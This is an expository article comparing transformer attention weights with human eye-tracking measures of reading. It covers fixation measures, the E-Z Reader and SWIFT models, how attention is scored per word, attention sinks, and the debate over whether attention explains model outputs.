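# Transformer attention and human reading attention: how far they resemble each other and what that shows about the brain

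## What attention means in a reader and in a transformer

In psychology, attention is the selection of some information for processing at the expense of the rest. In a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, attention is a calculation that produces a set of weights for each word in a text. These weights determine how much every other word contributes to the network's internal representation of that word. Both processes favour some words over others, and since about 2020 researchers have compared them directly, usually by checking a model's weights against recordings of where readers look and for how long.

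Transformer attention and human reading attention share a name, but it is less clear whether they have anything else in common. Agreement between measurements of the two cannot settle the question, because long or rare words might score high on both for unrelated reasons. The answer depends largely on what each process does, step by step.

### How the eyes move through a text

Readers see a page in brief, still views, three or four a second, although they often have the impression of seeing a whole line or even a whole page at once. Rayner (2009), in *Eye movements and attention in reading, scene perception, and visual search*, a review of eye-tracking research, calls this impression an illusion. The eyes alternate between fixations, in which they stay nearly still on one spot, and saccades, the jumps from one spot to the next. In silent reading, the average fixation lasts 225 to 250 milliseconds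 and the average saccade covers seven to nine letters, though single fixations can be as short as 50 milliseconds or longer than 600. The visual system suppresses its input during a saccade, so readers take in text only during fixations.

The eyes have to jump because sharp vision is limited to the fovea, the central two degrees of the visual field, which covers about six letters of ordinary print. Acuity drops quickly in the parafovea, which extends to about five degrees on either side. To find out how much of that blurred zone readers use, experimenters track the gaze and replace all the text outside a window that moves with the eyes with wrong letters. They widen the window until people read normally. For English, the useful region runs from three or four letters left of the fixated point to 14 or 15 letters right of it. If only the fixated word and the next one are intact, readers slow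 down by about 10 percent and do not notice that the rest of the line is nonsense.

Only about half of all saccades move the eyes from one word to the next. The rest skip words, go back to earlier text or land on the same word again. Readers skip about 30 percent of words, according to *Parafoveal processing in reading* (Schotter, Angele and Rayner, 2011). Rayner reports that they fixate about 85 percent of content words but only 35 percent of function words such as *of* and *the*. He puts backward saccades at 10 to 15 percent of the total in skilled readers, while *Bayesian parameter estimation for the SWIFT model of eye-movement control during reading* (Seelig, Rabe and colleagues, 2019) gives 5 to 10 percent. Differences between the texts may explain part of the gap, because harder text brings more backward saccades. Most backward saccades reach only the previous word.

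An eye tracker therefore produces a list of fixations, which researchers condense into a few numbers per word. Suppose a reader's eyes land on *attorney* for 220 milliseconds, shift within the word and stay for another 180, move on, and come back later for 250. The first fixation duration is 220 milliseconds. Gaze duration, the time on the word during the first pass before the eyes leave it, is 400. Total reading time adds the later visit and comes to 650. The rereading count is one. *Oculomotor Behavior of L2 Readers with Typologically Distant L1 Background* divides such measures into early ones, such as gaze duration, and late ones, such as total reading time, according to the stage of processing behind them. A skipped word has no gaze duration, and as Schotter and colleagues point out, the missing values are concentrated on common, predictable and grammatical words. Anyone who compares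 reading times with another measure has to decide how to treat these missing values.

Researchers who use such numbers to study the mind rely on the eye-mind assumption, which Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter named in 1980. It holds that the eyes stay on a word for as long as the reader is processing it. *SEAM* (Rabe, Paape and colleagues, 2023) shows why the strong version fails. In one of its example sentences, *attorney* is the subject of *complained*, and ten words stand between the two. Readers can't finish processing *attorney* until they reach the verb, and by then their eyes have left the noun. They mostly recover the noun from memory instead of looking back at it, and one influential theory holds that they do so by cue-based retrieval. Readers also often begin processing a word while their eyes are still on an earlier one, and may finish after their eyes have moved on. Fixation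 time is therefore a good but incomplete indicator of processing.

### What makes readers look longer

Word length has the most obvious effect on eye movements. Readers fixate words of two or three letters only about a quarter of the time, and words of eight letters or more almost always. *Presenting the Signers' Eye-movements in English Reading (SEER) Corpus*, which compares deaf early signers with hearing readers, reports that length affected every eye-movement measure. Readers skipped longer words less often, reread them more and fixated them for longer. Length and the spaces between words also guide where the eyes go next. Rayner's review reports that removing the spaces slows readers of English by as much as 30 to 50 percent.

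A word's frequency, or how common it is in the language, has more effect on how long the eyes stay on it. Readers fixate common words for less time and skip them more often. In the SEER data, frequency affected every measure except the rate of backward saccades from the word.

The third influence is how predictable a word is from what precedes it. Psychologists used to estimate this by asking people to guess the next word. The usual measure now is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the word's probability in its context:

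$$\text{surprisal}(w_t) = -\log P(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

With base-2 logarithms, a word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 and a word with probability 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10. According to surprisal theory, as *Cognitive Processes of Probabilistic Prediction in Reading* describes it, the effort of processing a word is proportional to its surprisal, so halving a word's probability adds the same amount of effort whatever the initial probability. Less predictable words take longer to read, and in the SEER corpus surprisal affected skipping and the early duration measures. Researchers increasingly take the probabilities from language models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2. This complicates any comparison with attention, because the same network can supply both the attention weights and the surprisal values, and the two may well overlap.

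Length, frequency and surprisal are also correlated, because long words tend to be rare and rare words tend to be hard to predict. Schotter and colleagues warn that an analysis of a large body of natural text can credit one property with the effect of another that the analyst left out. For example, an analyst who includes attention weights but not word length in a statistical model of reading times could mistake an effect of length for an effect of the weights.

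When a sentence first seems to have one structure and then turns out to have another, readers often look back at the earlier part. *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected* describes this as one of the best-known effects in the field.

Reading also depends on the reader's goal, which can change while the text stays the same. To study this, Berzak, Malmaud and colleagues (2025), in *OneStop*, recorded 360 people reading *Guardian* articles paragraph by paragraph and answering one question about each paragraph. Half of the participants saw the question before the paragraph and could look for the answer, while the other half saw it only afterwards. Both groups read the same text, and the dataset marks the part of each paragraph, about 32 words on average, that holds the information needed to answer. Three earlier comparisons of this kind, reviewed in *Decoding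 Reading Goals from Eye Movements* (2024), all found substantial differences in fixations and saccades, especially in and around the critical part. *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025) adds that the size of the change depends on how relevant a passage is to the task. Word length, frequency and surprisal cannot produce that pattern by themselves. For example, *Tuesday* is equally long and common whether or not the reader wants to know the date.

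### Where the eyes are and where attention is

Psychologists distinguish overt attention, which shows in where the eyes point, from covert attention, which can shift while the eyes stay still. In simple laboratory tasks, people can look at a mark while attending to something off to the side. Rayner thinks that in reading, the eyes and attention are mostly in the same place, and that when they separate, it is because attention has already moved to where the eyes are about to go.

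There is decent evidence that covert attention, and not eyesight alone, limits what a reader takes in. The retina is about equally sharp to the left and right of the fovea, yet readers of English use far more text on the right, and readers of Hebrew, which runs right to left, use more on the left. In another study, experimenters enlarged letters with distance from the fixated point to offset the loss of acuity, and the useful region still ended about 14 letters to the right. In a third line of work, experimenters put a wrong word where the next word should be and swap in the right one during the saccade. Readers who had a valid preview spend 30 to 50 milliseconds less on the word than readers who did not.

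An eye tracker records only overt attention. To study covert attention, researchers rely on models of eye-movement control. The two models that have dominated the field disagree about whether attention goes to one word at a time, which is the point that matters most for a comparison with transformers.

E-Z Reader holds that it does. Reichle, Pollatsek and Rayner, in *Using E-Z Reader to Simulate Eye Movements in Nonreading Tasks*, split word recognition into two stages. The first is a familiarity check, a quick sign that the reader is about to recognise the word, and its completion starts the programming of a saccade. The second is lexical access, the retrieval of the word's meaning, and its completion moves covert attention to the next word. The average time for the familiarity check, in milliseconds, is

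$$t(L_1) = 104 - 3.5 \ln(\text{frequency}) - 39 \times \text{predictability}$$

where frequency counts occurrences per million words and predictability is the share of people who guess the word from its context. (In that same share of cases the model treats the word as already guessed, and the check takes no time.) An unpredictable word that occurs once per million needs 104 milliseconds, and one that occurs a thousand times per million needs 80. Lexical access takes a further 34 percent of that time. For the rare word it comes to 35 milliseconds, and the shift of attention needs another 25, so attention reaches the next word 60 milliseconds after the familiarity check. The saccade takes 150 milliseconds to program. Covert attention therefore arrives about 90 milliseconds before the eyes set off, and the preview benefit comes from that interval. For the common word the lead grows to 98 milliseconds,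 which fits the finding that readers get more preview when the current word is easy.

SWIFT spreads attention over several words at once. Each word has an activation that rises while the reader is recognising it and falls again afterwards, and words near the fixated point gain activation fastest. When a saccade is due, the probability that word *m* becomes the target is its share of the total activation, which Seelig and colleagues write as

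$$\pi_m(t) = \frac{a_m(t)^{\gamma}}{\sum_j a_j(t)^{\gamma}}$$

The exponent γ controls how strongly the choice favors the most active word. When γ is very high, the most active word is always chosen. When γ = 1, each word's probability equals its share of the total activity, and when γ is near zero, the choice is nearly random. A timer triggers saccades, whether or not any stage of word recognition is complete. A difficult word under the eyes slows the timer, so it still gets a longer fixation.

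*Eyettention II* (Deng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) finds more differences than similarities between E-Z Reader and SWIFT, although both account for the effects of frequency and predictability on fixation times and skipping. One test would be whether the next word influences how long the eyes stay on the current one. If readers process words strictly in turn, the meaning or frequency of the next word should make no difference yet. Large collections of natural reading data tend to show such an influence, but controlled experiments tend not to. Rayner advises caution and suggests that some saccades fall short of their target, leaving the eyes on one word while attention is already on the next. He has a stake in the dispute because he helped develop E-Z Reader, but his explanation is reasonable and the question remains open. Both models are weak on backward saccades. In E-Z Reader, these happen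 when a reader fails to integrate a word into the sentence, which the model treats as a chance event with a probability of 1 percent. In SWIFT, the eyes return to words whose recognition is incomplete. *The Information Gathering Framework*, which is devoted to backward saccades, notes that neither model claims to cover the full pattern.

### How a transformer computes attention

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Most earlier translation networks were recurrent, meaning they processed a sentence one position at a time and carried a running summary forward. They often had an attention mechanism as well, which the transformer kept while removing the recurrence.

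A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the original model. Because the attention calculation ignores word order, the model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. It then multiplies the resulting vector by each of three matrices learned in training to get three new vectors, called the query, key and value after terms from database search. The query represents the information sought from other tokens, the key represents what a token can be matched on, and the value represents the content a token passes along.

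Next comes the comparison. The network takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of every token, that is, it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. A large dot product means a good match. It divides each result by the square root of *d*, the length of the key vectors, and passes the scores through the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

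$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The shares are the attention weights. Finally the network multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds everything up, and the sum is the output for the current token. With all queries, keys and values stacked into matrices *Q*, *K* and *V*, the whole procedure fits on one line:

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

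In a simplified example, the token *complained* from the earlier sentence can attend to only three tokens, with invented match scores of 2 for *attorney*, 1 for *secretary* and 0 for *visitor*. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output for *complained* is then 0.67 times the value of *attorney*, plus 0.24 times that of *secretary*, plus 0.09 times that of *visitor*, so even the token with the lowest score contributes a little.

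Dividing by √*d* makes the weights less concentrated. With keys of length 64, the divisor is 8, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 come from raw dot products of 16, 8 and 0. Without the division, *attorney* would get more than 0.999 of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores this extreme leave the network with almost nothing to learn from, because small changes to the matrices would hardly change the weights.

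One such calculation is an attention head. Each layer of the original model runs eight heads side by side, each with its own matrices and keys of length 64, and joins their outputs. Using eight heads lets the model weight the same tokens in eight different ways, where a single head would have to average over everything that might be relevant. When Vaswani and colleagues inspected individual heads, many seemed to follow the grammar or meaning of the sentence. A small conventional network then processes each position separately and passes the result to the next layer, which repeats the procedure with new matrices. The original encoder has six layers. From the second layer on, the vector at the position of *attorney* already includes contributions from other tokens, so a high weight on that position is not exactly a high weight on the word itself.

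The two main designs differ in which tokens may contribute. An encoder lets each token draw on the whole text, so *attorney* can receive information from *complained* as well as the other way round. A decoder lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. It does this by setting the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. If *visitor* in the example were a later token, the weights of the other two would rise to 0.73 and 0.27. The 2017 model joined an encoder for the source sentence to a decoder for the translation. Many later models keep only one of the two. BERT is an encoder trained to fill in missing words, while the GPT and Llama models are decoders trained to predict the next token. A decoder more closely resembles someone reading a sentence for the first time, who has at most a blurred preview of the next word or two.

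### Where the two part ways

If each activation is written as the exponential of a score, SWIFT's rule for choosing a target becomes softmax, with γ as a multiplier on the scores. Activations of 7.39, 2.72 and 1 with γ = 1 give target probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the same numbers as above. Psychologists used this rule for many kinds of choices well before anyone built a transformer, so the match is less remarkable than it looks. In SWIFT the eyes go to a single word, and 0.67 is the chance that it will be the one with the highest activation, whereas a transformer combines all three words at once in those proportions.

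A reader's eyes can be in only one place at a time, and each stop takes about a quarter of a second. A longer look at one word delays all the words after it. A transformer computes the weights for all tokens in a layer in the same matrix multiplication. *Machine Learning* (2025), a textbook account, lists the absence of sequential processing among the method's advantages. The layers do run one after another, but their number stays the same however long the text is. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of weights. The size of a weight doesn't affect the amount of computation, so multiplying a value by 0.67 takes as much work as multiplying it by 0.09.

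The contrast with transformers is sharper for eye movements than for covert attention. If SWIFT is right, readers process several words in parallel, but only within a span of a few words and more slowly towards its edges. Ordinary transformer attention has no such span, and a token 500 positions back is as easy to reach as the adjacent one. In *Eyettention*, Deng, Reich and colleagues (2023) built a neural network to predict where readers look next. They had to add the limit by confining the attention weights to a window around the fixated word and making them decrease with distance.

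Transformer attention also has a fixed total, unlike reading time. The weights always add up to 1, so one token can gain only what others lose, and a hard sentence gets the same total as an easy one. People slow down on difficult text, with longer fixations, shorter saccades and more backward saccades.

Finally, each attention weight relates a pair of tokens, while a reading time is measured for a single word. A sentence of 20 tokens yields 400 weights per head, or 19,200 across the 48 heads of the original transformer's encoder. An eye-tracking record of one person reading the same sentence contains at most 20 gaze durations, so researchers have to condense the weights into one score per word before comparing them with reading times.

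How much these differences matter depends on the level of description. David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, held that an information-processing system needs description at three levels: the problem it solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical machinery that carries out the algorithm. A pocket calculator and a child with pencil and paper solve the same problem when they add two numbers, but they use different algorithms and very different machinery. A reader who reaches *complained* and a transformer that processes the same token both need to connect the verb with the right noun, so they are alike at the level of the problem. The reader's serial fixations and the transformer's parallel weighting are different algorithms, at least as far as the eyes are concerned. The machinery also differs, since one system is made of neurons and the other runs on computer chips, though in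 principle quite different machinery can carry out the same algorithm.

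## How attention weights are turned into a score for each word

BERT-base, an encoder that researchers often compare with human readers, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a text of 20 tokens yields 144 tables of weights, or 57,600 numbers. Researchers have no agreed way of reducing these to one score per word, so two of them can get different attention scores for the same word from the same model and sentence.

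### Directions, layers and heads

Each table has a row for every token that collects information and a column for every token that supplies it. Every row adds up to 1, so row totals can't distinguish one word from another. Column totals differ between words, and the average of a word's column measures the attention it receives across the text. Mouratidi and Poesio (2025), in *Comparing Eye-gaze and Transformer Attention Mechanisms in Reading Tasks*, scored words this way in BERT and Llama 3.1. They put instructions similar to those given to the human participants before each sentence, and included attention from the instruction words in the scores. Then they divided each word's score by the total for its sentence.

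Another option is to use only the last-layer row for the summary token, which BERT adds to the start of every text. A classifier built on BERT bases its answer on that token's final vector, so the row could indicate which words mattered for the answer. But in models fine-tuned for various tasks, *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) found that the row's highest weight usually fell on the separator, a marker that BERT adds to the end of a text and that human readers don't see. In the other tasks it fell on punctuation.

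The heads also do different things. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran BERT-base on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. One head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs with 87 percent accuracy, while the best rule based on a fixed distance is 40 percent accurate. Four other heads give more than half of their weight to the previous token. If a head gave all its weight to the previous token, every token but the last would receive a total weight of 1. The head would then not help a score based on attention received distinguish those tokens, however useful it was to the model. Averaging over a layer mixes heads like these with specialised ones, such as the direct-object head.

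Researchers disagree about which layer to use. *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code* (2026), a study of programmers, averages heads 10 to 16 of the final layer, citing an earlier finding that attention there is the most human-like. Mouratidi and Poesio cite several studies of ordinary reading that found the best match in the early layers.

Instead of averaging the 144 heads, a researcher can use each one as a predictor in a regression and fit the coefficients that best reproduce the reading times. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026) keeps every layer and head separate for its predictors. This preserves the differences between heads, but a regression with so many coefficients also fits noise. With 200 reading times, 144 predictors made of random numbers would account for about 72 percent of the variance on average, compared with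 about 2 percent with 7,000 reading times.

Choosing the single head that matches best is risky for the same reason, since the best of 144 will look good partly by luck. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026), which compares attention to images, guards against this with five-fold cross-validation, choosing the head on four fifths of the images and testing it on the remaining fifth. The same head came out best all five times, so luck is an unlikely explanation. In *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022) instead used the human data to pick the best last-layer head separately for each sentence. This favoured single heads, but they still generally matched gaze less well than attention flow, a method that combines all the layers.

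### Words that become several tokens

Eye trackers record reading times for whole words, but a transformer may split a word into several tokens. Suppose it splits "The tokenization failed" into four tokens, "The token ization failed", and gives each a weight of 0.25. Adding the weights of the two tokens in "tokenization" gives the word a score of 0.50, twice that of each other word, while taking the larger of the two weights gives it 0.25, the same as the others.

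For split words, which they encountered about 8 percent of the time, Clark and colleagues sum the weights that the pieces receive and average the weights that they give, so each word's outgoing attention still totals 1. Mouratidi and Poesio and Brandl and colleagues take the maximum instead.

The choice between summing and taking the maximum matters because tokenisers mostly split long and rare words, and people look longer at those words anyway. With summing, even a model that spread its attention evenly would produce scores that correlate with reading times. Taking the maximum prevents that, but it ignores the fact that two pieces with a weight of 0.25 each both pass on information. Researchers can check for this problem by running the analysis both ways or by including the number of tokens per word as a control.

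### Attention sinks and the advantage of early words

Softmax makes the attention weights for each token add up to 1 in every head, even when no token in the text is relevant to what the head does. Much of the surplus weight goes to a few tokens with little or no relevant meaning, which researchers call attention sinks. In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, Clark and colleagues found that more than half of all attention went to the separators, compared with about 1/64 if it had been spread evenly. For example, the head that links objects to verbs mostly attends to a separator when the current word is not a noun. From layer 5 on, small changes in the attention to separators hardly affect the model's output. Clark and colleagues suspect that a head attending to a separator is effectively doing nothing.

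In decoders the sink is usually the first token, often a marker for the start of the text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that almost 80 percent of the attention went to this marker for a typical prompt in the largest Llama 3.1 model. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a lower figure for a model with 15 billion parameters, 46.7 percent on average and 83 percent in one layer. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that an ordinary word in first position also attracts weight, whatever its meaning. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) traces this to the structure of decoders, in which every later token can attend to the first one, but the first can attend only to itself.

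Barbero and colleagues examined one attention head in Gemma 7B and found that the start marker had the smallest value vector of all the tokens. A large weight times a tiny vector adds almost nothing, so the head leaves the current representation nearly unchanged. They argue that this stops the many layers from blending all the tokens together. When they replaced one word in a prompt, such as *greatest* with *best*, the change spread much further through the network if they had removed the start marker. As a sink, the first token may also carry information about the whole input, according to recent work cited in *BOS Summary* (2026). In either case, a large weight on the first token is not a sign that the first word of a sentence is especially important to the model.

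The usual remedy is to drop the special tokens and rescale the remaining weights, but the result depends on whether the rescaling comes before or after averaging the heads. For example, one head might give 0.95 of its attention to a special token, 0.04 to word A and 0.01 to word B, while a second gives nothing to the special token, 0.4 to A and 0.6 to B. Averaging first gives B the higher score, 0.305 to 0.22 before rescaling. Rescaling first changes the first head's weights to 0.8 and 0.2, so A scores higher, 0.6 to 0.4. Rescaling first gives both heads equal weight in the word scores, even though the first head gave only 0.05 of its attention to words.

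In decoders, early words tend to score higher even without an attention sink. If every token in a four-token text spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can attend to, the first token receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, about 2.08, and the last receives 0.25. Dividing each total by the number of tokens that can attend to that word reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, since the first token still averages 0.52 and the last 0.25. The bias disappears if the researcher multiplies each row of attention weights by the number of tokens available to it before dividing. Without a correction like this, a score from GPT or Llama partly measures how near a word is to the start of the text.

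### Attention flow and gradient saliency

Weights from a single high layer are a poor guide to the original words, because the vectors there are already mixtures. Each layer also adds its output to its input instead of replacing it, an arrangement called a residual connection, so part of every token's content passes straight up. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of tracing attention back to the original words. Both begin by averaging the heads in each layer. To account for the residual connection, they replace each table of weights *W* with

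$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

where *I* stands for every token passing on its own content unchanged.

Attention flow treats the network as a system of pipes. Every token in every layer is a junction, and the attention weight between two junctions is the capacity of the pipe that joins them. A word's score is the largest amount that could flow from it to a chosen junction in the top layer without exceeding any pipe's capacity. Suppose *attorney* is connected to that junction by two separate routes, one with capacities 0.5 and 0.4, the other with 0.2 and 0.6. Each route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the score is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Attention rollout instead multiplies the weights along each route and adds the results, which gives 0.20 + 0.12 = 0.32.

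Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a small six-layer encoder trained to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the relevant word is *key*. They replaced one token at a time with a blank and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. Raw attention correlated with this measure at 0.69 in the first layer, but only between −0.11 and 0.29 in layers 2 to 6. Attention flow reached 0.70 by the third layer and stayed there. It did not show the same advantage in a small version of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews are positive, where they compared the scores with input gradients and no method's correlation exceeded 0.14. Attention flow is better supported than raw weights, but the strong result comes from one small model and a task in which a single word usually determines the answer.

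The method is also slow on long texts, since doubling the length multiplies the computing time by up to 16. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Attention Flows for General Transformers* that words' individual flow scores can add up to more than the words can send together, so the scores are not shares of a total. Suppose two words feed into the same junction, each through a pipe with a capacity of 0.5, and only 0.5 can leave the junction. Each word scores 0.5 by itself, but together they can still send only 0.5. Metzger and colleagues therefore reject an earlier argument that flow divides credit fairly between words.

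In a decoder, early words have more routes to the top layer. If all weights were equal, the first of 20 tokens would get 20 times the flow of the last. Metzger and colleagues divide each flow by a number meant to give all words equal scores when the weights are equal. But the word's own position cancels out in their printed formula, so anyone who adopts it should first check it on equal weights. Mouratidi and Poesio, who used a weighting based on this work for Llama, suspect that the correction diluted the signal.

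Gradient saliency avoids attention weights altogether. It measures how much the model's output would change if the vector of an input token changed slightly. For output *y* and input vector *x* of token *j*, one common version is

$$s_j = \sum_i \left| \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_{j,i}} \right|$$

that is, the sum of the sensitivities to each number in the vector. Mouratidi and Poesio computed it with every token in turn as the prediction target and averaged the results. Because the gradient passes through the whole network, it reflects the value vectors and the layers between the attention steps, which attention weights leave out. A sink with a tiny value vector gets no credit merely for its large weight. The limitation is that a gradient describes very small changes, and deleting a word is a large one. A good match between saliency and reading times would also say nothing about attention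 as a mechanism, although the literature often files both under "model attention".

### Measuring the match with reading times

Once each word has a single attention score, the simplest way to compare the scores with reading times is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points fit a straight line, while Spearman's uses only the rank order. If four words have attention scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and reading times of 200, 220, 250 and 600 milliseconds, Spearman's correlation is 1 because the two orders match. Pearson's is 0.84 because the last reading time is far from the line. Spearman's is safer for reading times because a few of them are very long. Brandl and colleagues computed both and found hardly any difference.

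Pooling words from sentences of different lengths can by itself create a correlation between human and model scores. When each score is a word's share of its sentence's total, words average 0.20 in a five-word sentence and 0.05 in a 20-word sentence, in both the human and the model data. The pooled scores are then correlated even if the model ranks the words within each sentence at random. Calculating the correlation within each sentence and averaging the results avoids this.

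A correlation also can't show whether attention explains anything about reading times beyond what word length, frequency and surprisal explain. To test this, researchers fit one regression with the text features alone and another that adds attention, then compare how much of the variation in reading times each explains. They should compare them on text that wasn't used for fitting, because even useless predictors improve the fit to the data used to estimate their coefficients. Mouratidi and Poesio held out 20 percent of their data. Their text features were frequency, length, surprisal and whether the word was a content or a function word. They took surprisal from the same model as the attention.

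The highest score a model can reach, called the noise ceiling, is below 1 because reading times are noisy and readers differ. One way to estimate it is to split the readers into two groups, average the times in each, and correlate the two averages. Mouratidi and Poesio used the ZuCo dataset, as did Brandl and colleagues. It has 12 readers, which would make two groups of six. If the groups correlated at 0.80, the reliability of the full average would be 2 × 0.80 / 1.80, or 0.89, by a standard formula. The ceiling is the square root of that, 0.94. A model that correlated with the average reader at 0.50 would then have reached 53 percent of the ceiling. The ceiling is lower for a single reader, so the same correlation would be a larger percentage of it.

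With 12 layers, two directions, two rules for split words and two kinds of correlation, a researcher already has 96 possible analyses of one model. The highest of the 96 results is weak evidence unless the researcher chose that analysis beforehand or confirmed the result on new data.

### Do attention weights explain what a model does?

This section has so far assumed that words with higher weights are more important. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested that assumption on text classification, question answering and judgments about whether one sentence follows from another. Their models were mostly recurrent networks with a single attention layer, not transformers. They argued that if weights explain an output, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the output.

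Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not consistently match other measures of a word's importance, and that changing the weights did not always change the model's output. The average rank correlation between attention and gradients was below 0.5 on every dataset, and about 0.1 on one set of newsgroup posts. Measuring importance by leaving out one word at a time gave similar results. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the output almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the model's attention was mainly on *waste*. They moved it to *was*, and the prediction stayed the same.

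Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked only whether the weights identify what matters to the layer directly above. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the classification changed, then did the same with a randomly chosen weight. Removing the highest weight usually had the larger effect, which supports attention as a measure of importance. But in 84 to 90 percent of the documents, neither removal changed the classification, although these models typically spread their attention over ten sentences or fewer. When Serrano and Smith removed weights one after another until the classification changed, ranking them by gradients often required fewer removals than ranking them by attention. They concluded that attention is only a noisy predictor of importance.

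Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the weak correlations but disputed the conclusion drawn from swapping the weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without using the part of the network that normally computes them. The film reviews in the data average 179 tokens, and the model reduces each review to a single number, so it's unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result. Finding another set that does so doesn't show that the original weights fail to explain the result.

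Wiegreffe and Pinter also replaced the learned weights with equal ones. On two news datasets performance barely fell, so attention did little there and those datasets can't settle the question. They then trained complete models to imitate the original predictions while keeping their attention weights as different as possible. The models succeeded, so very different weights can accompany nearly the same predictions even without tampering. But when they used the weights to guide a simpler network that processes each word in isolation, the original weights were much more useful than the imitators' on three of four datasets, so the original weights had picked up something about which words matter. For film reviews, the simple network scored 0.905 (out of 1) with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitators' weights.

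Much of the disagreement is about the word "explanation". A plausible explanation makes sense to people, while a faithful one reflects how the model arrived at its output. Wiegreffe and Pinter defend attention as a source of plausible explanations, but agree that anyone who wants the one faithful explanation should hesitate to rely on it. Later work has narrowed the dispute but not ended it. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes tests in which attention agreed with other importance measures when the task involved two texts, such as a question and a passage, but not when it involved one. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that most of the early experiments used classification models, which leaves GPT and Llama largely untested. The research on sinks also shows that even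 a very large weight has little effect if the value vector is tiny, a point neither side made in 2019.

Someone who only wants to predict reading times can use any score that works on held-out text, even if it doesn't reflect how the model produces its output. But to argue that a model and a reader process a sentence in similar ways, they need a score that reflects something that affects the model's output. Otherwise, they are comparing gaze, which is an imperfect sign of the reader's processing, with a score that may not be a sign of the model's processing at all.

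Brandl and colleagues found that a score can resemble human gaze more closely yet be worse at picking out the words a model needs to answer correctly. They fed words to fine-tuned BERT models in order of importance, as ranked by each of several scores, and measured how quickly the probability of the right answer rose. The best orders came from two small networks trained from scratch for the task, although their scores resembled human gaze much less than attention flow did. Attention flow spreads importance over many words, as readers do, while the small networks concentrate it on the few that decide the answer.

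*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) reports a similar split between heads in a task where people and models had to complete patterns of symbols. In all 17 models, one family of heads concentrated on the places where people looked, but those heads did not do the computing. Some of the heads that did the computing attended to the same symbol, so where a head attended could not show whether it was involved in the computing.

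## How closely attention scores match reading times

The earliest comparisons found almost no match. In 2020 Ekta Sood and colleagues tracked people's eyes while they read passages and answered questions about them, then compared the recordings with attention in XLNet, a relative of BERT. The correlation was −0.16 and not statistically significant. A year later Nora Hollenstein and Lisa Beinborn also found only a weak correlation between attention and gaze, according to *A Cross-lingual Comparison of Human and Model Relative Word Importance* (Morger, Brandl and colleagues, 2022). Both teams took their attention weights from the last layer. In the 2021 study, gradient saliency tracked gaze much more closely than attention did, and Mouratidi and Poesio later matched that result with a score of 0.68.

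### The first layer matches best in encoders

In *Eye Gaze and Self-attention*, Bensemann, Peng and colleagues (2022) tested every layer of 31 versions of 11 models that see the whole text at once, most of them descended from BERT. They used six eye-tracking datasets of people reading English. For each word, they compared its share of the sentence's attention, averaged over heads, with its share of the total reading time. The first layer had the highest correlation in 66.2 percent of cases. In the rest, its correlation was on average 0.055 lower than the best layer's. For a version of BERT that ignores capital letters, the first layer's correlation ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, depending on what people were reading and why.

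The first layer is also where the model has processed the sentence least. Its queries and keys come from vectors that each represent one token and its position, because the model has not yet mixed information between tokens. A word scores high there if its vector attracts attention from most other words, largely regardless of the sentence's meaning. Mouratidi and Poesio, who found the same pattern, take it as a hint that people and models are most alike in low-level processing. The pattern could also mean that first-layer scores mainly reflect properties of the word itself, such as how common it is, and that readers' eyes respond to those properties too.

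The number of parameters, the values a network learns, made little difference to the correlations. BERT-large has 340 million parameters and BERT-base has 110 million, and their correlations were similar. The same was true of DeBERTa, a later encoder whose largest versions have 1.5 billion. Training mattered more, as RoBERTa shows. It has the same architecture as BERT but was trained for longer on more data, and on one set of ordinary reading its correlation was 0.54, compared with 0.72 for BERT. Bensemann and colleagues note that the models that matched readers less well were usually better at language tasks.

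### One novel, three different correlations

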